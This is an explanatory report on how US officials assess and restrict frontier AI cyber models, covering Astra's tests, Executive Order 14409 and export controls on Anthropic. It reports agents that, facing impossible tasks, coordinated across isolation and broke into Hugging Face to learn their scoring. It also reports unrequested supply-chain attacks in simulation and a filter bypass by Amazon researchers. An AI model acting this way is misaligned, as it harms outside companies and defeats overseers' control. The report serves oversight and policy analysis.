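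In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. This was a more realistic test than Anthropic's Firefox test in April, which left out the sandbox. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are impressive, but they come from one browser and one operating system, and the threshold requires "many" systems. OpenAI didn't say how many others Astra had tried and failed to break into. It also didn't explain how much the experts did in the assessments they led, which matters because the first route to Critical requires the model to work without human help. OpenAI wrote the threshold before it tested Astra, so it couldn't change the threshold to fit the result, but someone at OpenAI still had to decide what counted as "many".

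OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers. Outsiders can study those flaws once a fix is public, but they still won't know how often Astra succeeds.

As a remedy, OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to chosen testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone wouldn't stop a patient attacker. If each of ten attempts independently had an 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 59%. OpenAI also has other filters and can ban accounts, so the real chance should be lower.

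UK AISI published its own findings in late September. According to The Next Web, the institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In some runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. Astra did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

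OpenAI had found the opposite. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time when it faced very hard or impossible tasks, and Astra never did. The two sets of tests were different, so both results may be accurate. A developer's tests can miss bad behavior that outside tests find, which is a good reason to have both. UK AISI's finding also suggests that Astra can carry out a complicated attack without detailed instructions, but it doesn't show whether the model could do so against many well-protected real systems.

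### When tests reached real companies

Some of the evidence was unplanned. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a collection of exploit-writing tasks. Astra wasn't involved. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some of them as early as April.

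These accidents lack a common weakness of planned tests, which is that the tester may choose an easy target. They are also hard to dismiss as marketing, because a company gains little by admitting that it lost control of its models. In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, could also contradict the company's account. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the attack, the kind of evidence the GTG-1002 report lacked.

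OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two people from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirmed that the attack was large and coordinated. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents (copies of a model that each use tools to work on a task) apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

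The investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

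OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 6% of them joined the message board. But over 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for several hours soon joined the attack. A tester who ran a few dozen agents separately would probably have missed this behaviour, because it depended on the agents finding each other.

OpenAI gave the investigators more records because they pointed out gaps in the first set. That set had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. The broader set brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

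There was still a lot the investigators couldn't see. OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They couldn't use the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. They also had no mandate to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much the attackers had compromised, or what in the training had led to the behaviour.

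Wijk and colleagues also report that they had far more material than they could read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They say the model made mistakes, tended to describe events from the attacking agents' point of view, and might have misled them without their noticing. They also admit to worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

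A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought OpenAI's terms were too restrictive for the company to take credit for an independent investigation, and wanted the kind of access that the US agency for investigating plane crashes gets. METR also wants more extensive investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would trace bad behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes address them, which could take weeks or months.

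The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that AI agents can break into a real company without anyone telling them to, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with a commercially available model. Hundreds of agents worked with their cyber filters off, and they found working passwords exposed on the internet. OpenAI says its usual safeguards would have prevented the attack. METR's team thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but didn't test this.

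The table compares the four claims and the Hugging Face attack.

| Case | What outsiders could check | What emerged later | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A small version, and later the full model | Five groups had copied it by August | Capability confirmed, but the delay was short and the harm is unknown |
| Biology ratings, 2025 and 2026 | The safeguards, but not the unprotected models | A trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices | Unknown for newer models and for experts |
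| GTG-1002, 2025 | Very little | Anthropic gave some of its reasons for blaming China | Misuse of Claude is likely, but the public can't verify the Chinese state's role |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's summary of its tests, and eventually two zero-days | UK AISI saw Astra make attacks that nobody had requested, in simulation | Strong capability, but "many" well-protected systems is unverified |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | The victim's timeline and METR's report | OpenAI's own systems were also compromised after the period METR studied | Break-in confirmed, but its causes and full extent are not |

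## How does the US government decide which models matter for national security?

The US government started with voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST, CAISI's parent institute, access to their major new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer. CAISI filled part of that gap in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials could then test most of the leading American models, but there was no public rule about which results should bring in the security agencies. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to set a threshold.

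### What the order sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework around it. The benchmark is a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director makes "the determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST had a say in designing the process but isn't listed among those consulted at this stage. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director sets the threshold or decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both, and objects that if one official both sets and applies the standard,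 no outside expert can catch mistakes.

The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help a trained team make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't count as covered. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company could hand over its model and never learn how it scored.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, although another section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

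The 30-day period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be months before the public does, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that version hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

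Sacks had a point, because officials can test a new model during the weeks companies usually spend adding safeguards and making it cheaper to run. If officials had to wait until this work was finished, the difference between the drafts would matter a lot. A 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75% of the four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models that UK AISI measured, and a 30-day wait would use up 14% to 25%.

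### How voluntary is it?

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so a company can ignore the framework without breaking the order. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that companies can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". He is right about models the NSA can already use, such as those on public sale, but the agency would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

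The order attaches no penalty to the label, but the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Companies will keep that in mind when deciding whether to cooperate. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expects that a voluntary scheme could become the standard everyone has to meet if most large developers join it.

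Some members of Congress want an openly mandatory system. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and the reviews would also look at chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and the company could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses and seem eager to investigate AI companies, but haven't settled how.

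### One model, step by step

Suppose the secret benchmark has 40 targets and a threshold of 20, and a company's new model, Heron, breaks into 26 of the targets. The order doesn't require officials to report any of this to Congress, so lawmakers learn only what they ask about and officials agree to tell them.

| Date | What happens | What the developer knows | What Congress knows | What the public knows |
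|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Staff begin using Heron | Its own test results | Nothing, unless the company tells it | Nothing |
| 10 March | The company asks whether Heron is covered | That it has asked, but perhaps not the threshold | Only what it learns by asking | Nothing |
| 25 March | The NSA's director decides that it is | The label, and the score if officials share it | Perhaps the decision, in a closed briefing | Nothing |
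| 1 April | The government gets access for 30 days | What access it gave, but not everything officials found | Perhaps a summary | Nothing |
| 1 May | Trusted partners get Heron | Who they are and why it wanted them | Perhaps the list | The partners, if somebody announces them |
| 15 June | Heron goes on sale | As before | As before | What Heron can do for customers, and whatever the company says about the review |

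If the company says nothing, its customers can't tell whether Heron scored below the threshold, went through the full 30 days, or never went to the government at all. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive", which told customers that a review had happened but not what officials thought of the model.

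It is also unclear what would happen if the two sides disagreed about the dates. Suppose the NSA got Heron on 1 April but didn't get a version without safeguards until 12 April. The company might count the 30 days from the first date, ending on 1 May, and the agency from the second, ending on 12 May. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that the order doesn't specify when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She would let the model go ahead unless the government named a legal power to stop it.

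### The framework is finished but unpublished

A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had met its 1 August deadline for the AI framework, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds. It has neither classified nor published the framework itself, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

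On 4 August, officials told a handful of companies at a briefing that the framework would stay private. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

Accounts differ about which companies had seen the framework by the day of the briefing. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published that day, said that those three and Meta had yet to see the details. Both accounts could be right if the companies had read an early draft but not the final text.

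Companies that weren't at the briefing have to decide whether to join the framework without seeing its terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out open-source developers, and that groups on the left and right want the text published. A company that knows the terms can plan its release around them, while a smaller rival may learn about a condition only when it is ready to launch. Leaving out open-source developers also makes the framework less effective for security, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

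People familiar with the plans have since told Politico that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American products and exempt cheaper ones. If so, Chinese open-weight models are outside the framework. This may not matter much for testing, because the NSA can download those models like anyone else. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wanted broader access in late August but didn't say which companies were taking part.

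The watchdog group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption* (Hale, 2026) covered the lawsuit on 3 September. Less than two weeks later, the government released 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was astonished by the speed but said the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

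In mid-October, the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't, since UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, which OpenAI had also submitted to the US government. But this case involves only one model and one close ally, and American officials may have given special permission.

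### Models that never leave the company

The government's 30 days come before a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff may never have to offer it for review. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, estimates that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Staff use the internal models to write code and help build the next model. The institute worries that a foreign spy could steal such a model and gain a better hacking tool than any the government's own defenders had. Officials might not know that the model existed.

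The Hugging Face attack, in which most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model, shows that a model can harm another company before it is released, even if no one steals it.

The order might already cover some internal models, since it lets developers ask about models "under development". But it doesn't say at what stage they should ask, and they don't have to. The institute suggests extending the voluntary framework to any model that matches or beats the company's best, requiring top companies to give the government access, or having them report regularly on what their internal models can do.

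The first two suggestions depend on how a model scores on the classified benchmark, which the company may be unable to run, so it might have to hand over the model to find out whether it should. Regular reports would avoid this problem because a company could use its own tests, but officials would again be relying on the company's word. Compulsory access also needs a legal basis. De Mooy argues that the government can't force companies to hand over models under the order, and would have to use something like the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry.

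More government access to AI models would also create more places to steal sensitive information from. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold such information about many companies' models. Officials could reduce this risk by testing a model on the developer's computers, but the developer might then see the secret tests.

### Who does the testing?

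The NSA's director makes the decision, but CAISSI has more experience of testing models with their developers, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says CAISSI has a role in the new framework. The order doesn't mention CAISSI or give it any new money, and its budget of $10 million a year is very little for this work. If each cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), 100 technical staff, which is fewer than UK AISI has, would cost $15 million a year before computing costs.

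The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the government hired one and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

De Mooy writes that, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The centre still publishes advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that it worked on with the NSA and CISA in the autumn, for developers whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing. The practices show developers how the centre thinks they should handle such incidents, but they don't give customers the results of its tests on particular models.

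In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to one of its offices informally.

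Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre was never legally independent of the president, because the Commerce Secretary also works for him, but the move would put the testers closer to the people who use their results. Kratsios and Cairncross are two of the officials whom the NSA's director must consult before making a determination. If they also manage the testers, the director may hear the same view twice and think it comes from two independent sources.

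UK AISI is also part of a government department, but it has more money and publishes results that outsiders can examine. Its reports on Mythos Preview were useful to people whether or not they believed Anthropic. But UK AISI chooses what to release and relies on companies for access, so its publications aren't a complete record of what it knows.

On 4 October, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Five days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The Force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*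 (2026) reports that the Force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators.

Clayton's job includes keeping the United States ahead in AI, which may conflict with slowing down an American model that looks dangerous. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment showed the administration treating model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy. Toh worried that this would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director still decides which models are covered. Much of the task force's visible work has instead been about company controls. On 3 December, its members met six companies and set dates for hiring outside auditors and holding board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials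 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

The NSA has good reasons to keep some of its work secret. A good hacking benchmark might use flaws and tools that only the agency knows about, and publishing them would show foreign services what the agency can detect and perhaps how it attacks. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new models, for both attack and defence, and that any state would want to keep this private.

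Secrecy also keeps the benchmark accurate. Developers usually train to a test to get a higher score, but here they might want a lower one. If a company knew the 40 targets in the Heron example, it could train the model to fail on 10 of those it had beaten. Heron would then score 16 and avoid the label, but it would still be just as good at attacking everything else.

These are strong arguments for hiding the tasks, the answers and the agency's tools. But an agency can sometimes prevent developers from training to the test without classifying the material. In July, NIST started a testbed that uses sequestered data, meaning test material it withholds from developers.

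The argument for secret thresholds is weaker. De Mooy compares them with export controls, where the government has published limits such as the length of an encryption key but kept its methods of assessment secret. The comparison is imperfect because engineers choose a key's length but have to test a model to find out how well it hacks. A company could also use an exact published score to work out how far to hold its model back. But officials could describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI has done for its Critical level, and foreign spies seem to gain little from reading that description.

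De Mooy would combine the secret benchmark with a public screen, so that developers knew in advance when to expect a review. Several laws and bills use the amount of computing that goes into training, often with a limit of 10²⁶ basic calculations. A common rule of thumb is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. With 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the limit. A company can calculate this total before training starts. But the screen is crude, because a small amount of extra training can make a model much better at hacking while barely changing the total. De Mooy therefore wants officials to also test for dangerous capabilities and update the criteria as the technology changes.

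The government should treat test results differently before and after a model's release. Announcing in March that Heron had passed the threshold would show thieves which company to target. By June, anyone could buy Heron and test it, so secrecy would matter much less. It matters even less when the company has already announced the danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. UK AISI's reports show that a government can publish success rates for a hacking test without giving attackers a usable exploit.

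Announcing that a model is not covered could be more sensitive. Suppose a foreign service has discovered that Heron is excellent at breaking into one kind of router. If the NSA then announced that Heron was below the threshold, the service might guess that the agency had missed this skill. Officials could deal with this by publishing how many models fell short each year instead of naming them.

Hiding the fact that a review took place is hard to justify. The government could say that the NSA tested 12 models in a year and labelled three of them (invented numbers) without revealing how it tests. There may be a reason to keep a single review secret while the model itself is secret, but that reason no longer applies once the company announces the model. The secrecy of the framework is even harder to defend on security grounds, since the government hasn't classified it. Semafor asked the White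 House why it was keeping the text private and got no reply.

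## What happened when the government restricted models on security grounds?

The government began restricting individual models before officials had finished the framework. Between April and July 2026, it objected to wider access for one Anthropic model, ordered the company to keep two others from foreign nationals, and asked OpenAI to limit a launch to a few customers.

### April: an objection to wider Mythos access

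In late April, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for a total of about 120. The White House told the company that it disagreed with the plan, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, but issued no public order.

The White House blocked wider access partly because officials feared that Anthropic had too few chips to serve new users without slowing down the government's own use of the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names Trump's adviser David Sacks among those who doubted Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

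The other reason was security, since more partners would create more chances for unauthorised access. A small group in a private online forum had already got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach would be 39% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120.

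The two reasons call for different remedies. More chips would settle the first, a large customer's complaint about its place in the queue, but would do nothing about leaks.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare suppliers. Anthropic said the expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, but didn't explain what had happened to the White House's objection.

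### June: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that releasing Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone would need safeguards that no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built. The company could reply that Fable 5 didn't offer those abilities, because its filters blocked even many harmless security requests, but then the safety of the release depended heavily on those filters.

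Amazon's researchers then found a way around them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told the government, according to a person close to the White House quoted in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

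The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or pull Fable 5, that he refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials had also consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

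A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports both this account and a different one, but the two may describe different parts of the same day. In the calls that followed, Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, so by then it knew roughly what the complaint was.

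The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. But he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter.

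Semafor reported a second possible motive, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The group might copy the model by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account had a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. He also notes that almost everything on the public record was second-hand, and much of it came from people with a stake in the dispute.

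### How serious was the bypass?

In April, Anthropic had stressed how much its model added, but it now defended itself by arguing that this particular bypass added nothing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It described the flaws it had seen as minor and previously known.

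The company later tested other models on the same examples. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

This is good evidence that those examples were harmless. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass could do, because Anthropic, like AISLE, tested flaws that somebody had already found. A better test would use the bypass on unfamiliar code and count the flaws that Fable 5 found and weaker models missed. Anthropic didn't describe such a test in its post.

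Anthropic also pointed out that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It had set its filters to block a buffer of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, and it said Amazon's finding fell within that buffer. It says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought much better of the original filters than the order implied. But the public has heard CAISI's view through Anthropic, the company it was testing.

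### How can export control reach a website?

Export controls once dealt mainly with things that cross a border, such as machines or technical data, but they can also apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is how the June order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

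The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

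The difficulty is deciding what Anthropic exports. When a customer in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the server. Sending the weights themselves to Toronto would be much easier to call an export.

Mayer Brown's lawyers write that the department had consistently treated remote use of software as outside its authority, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Its opinions saying so, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which it would probably not need if it already had that power. Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, argues more bluntly that there was no export to restrict.

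The government does have an argument. It is worried about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, and a foreign spy can use that ability without having the weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence, but they call it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world on that basis. Such a requirement covers people with no apparent tie to Chinese military intelligence, such as a Canadian lawyer drafting contracts, though a spy could pose as one of them.

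Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick about some of these problems on 18 June. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked what the order's factual basis was, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether officials had followed the public notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, a legal-technology company with Canadian developers sued on 23 June, arguing that no existing export category covers models in the cloud.

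### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreign nationals, and Anthropic stopped serving everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague. Checking passports would have taken far longer than the few hours Anthropic had.

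Checking who uses a model is even harder with business customers. If a bank connects Fable 5 to an internal program that 400 employees use, Anthropic sees only one account. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could break the rule if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

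Even a check that catches 99% of foreign nationals would leave many violations. If a service has 100 million users and 60 million of them are foreign nationals, 600,000 would still get in, and the company would risk penalties for serving them. Closing the service is the only safe choice until the company can improve the check or get a licence. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

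### How access returned

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials trusted known users more than they trusted filters. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

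The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing for joint research. These promises go well beyond repairing one bypass, which makes it hard to tell what officials were waiting for. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick announced his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable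 5".

The new filter shows that Anthropic could fix the problem, as officials had asked. But the filter took about two weeks to build and test, so Anthropic could not have finished it in the 90 minutes that its source described.

### GPT-5.6: asked to wait before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, wanted it to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request before a launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile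 users could get the model.

The comparison with Mythos was at least partly reasonable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that Sol, the most powerful version of GPT‑5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. But Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, it found bugs and pieces of an attack but didn't combine them into a working exploit by itself.

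About 20 organisations got the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It is less clear who chose them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which sounds like a notification. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

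OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. CAISI ran further tests, and on 8 July Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

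### Is this licensing without a statute?

Congress has passed no law requiring a licence to release an AI model, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any intention to create such a requirement. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has built a licensing system anyway. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and together those powers do.

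Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but people on the right have made the same complaint. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, wrote that an "informal" licensing regime had existed since Mythos. He objected that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

The three episodes match the description to different degrees.

| Episode | Did the company legally need permission? | Published criteria | What refusal risked |
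|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos Preview | No known requirement | None | Unclear |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, to serve foreign nationals | None | Civil and criminal penalties |
| GPT-5.6 | No known requirement | None | No stated penalty, two weeks after the order against Anthropic |

Only the June order was legally a licence requirement. The lack of criteria is arguably worse than a formal licensing system, because a company applying for an ordinary licence can at least read the rules. Conner imagines a government secretly letting the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election while making the Democrats wait. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that outsiders would have no way of knowing if it did.

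The administration says that its programme is voluntary and that it wanted Fable 5 back on the market. A senior official said it turned to export controls only as "a last resort", in remarks reported by IAPP. Sacks also denied any connection with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). The quick return of both models supports the administration's account, since a government that wanted to punish the company could have kept them off the market for longer. But the public evidence can't rule out that a grudge made officials quicker to act in the first place.

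### The case for acting fast

The best argument for the June order is that a dangerous model can do harm while officials are still arguing about it. Writing a regulation usually means publishing a draft and waiting for comments, which can take months. A company with a new product on sale also has a reason to judge a bypass of its model's safeguards minor.

An official may be right to stop a release even if the alarm is probably false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bypass is serious. If it is, leaving the model online for two weeks will cause $5 billion of damage. Taking it offline for those two weeks will cost its users $200 million either way. The expected damage from leaving it online is $500 million, so taking it offline is the better choice. If tests over the weekend cut the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to $50 million and the model should go back online, because keeping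 it offline is only worthwhile when the chance is above 4%.

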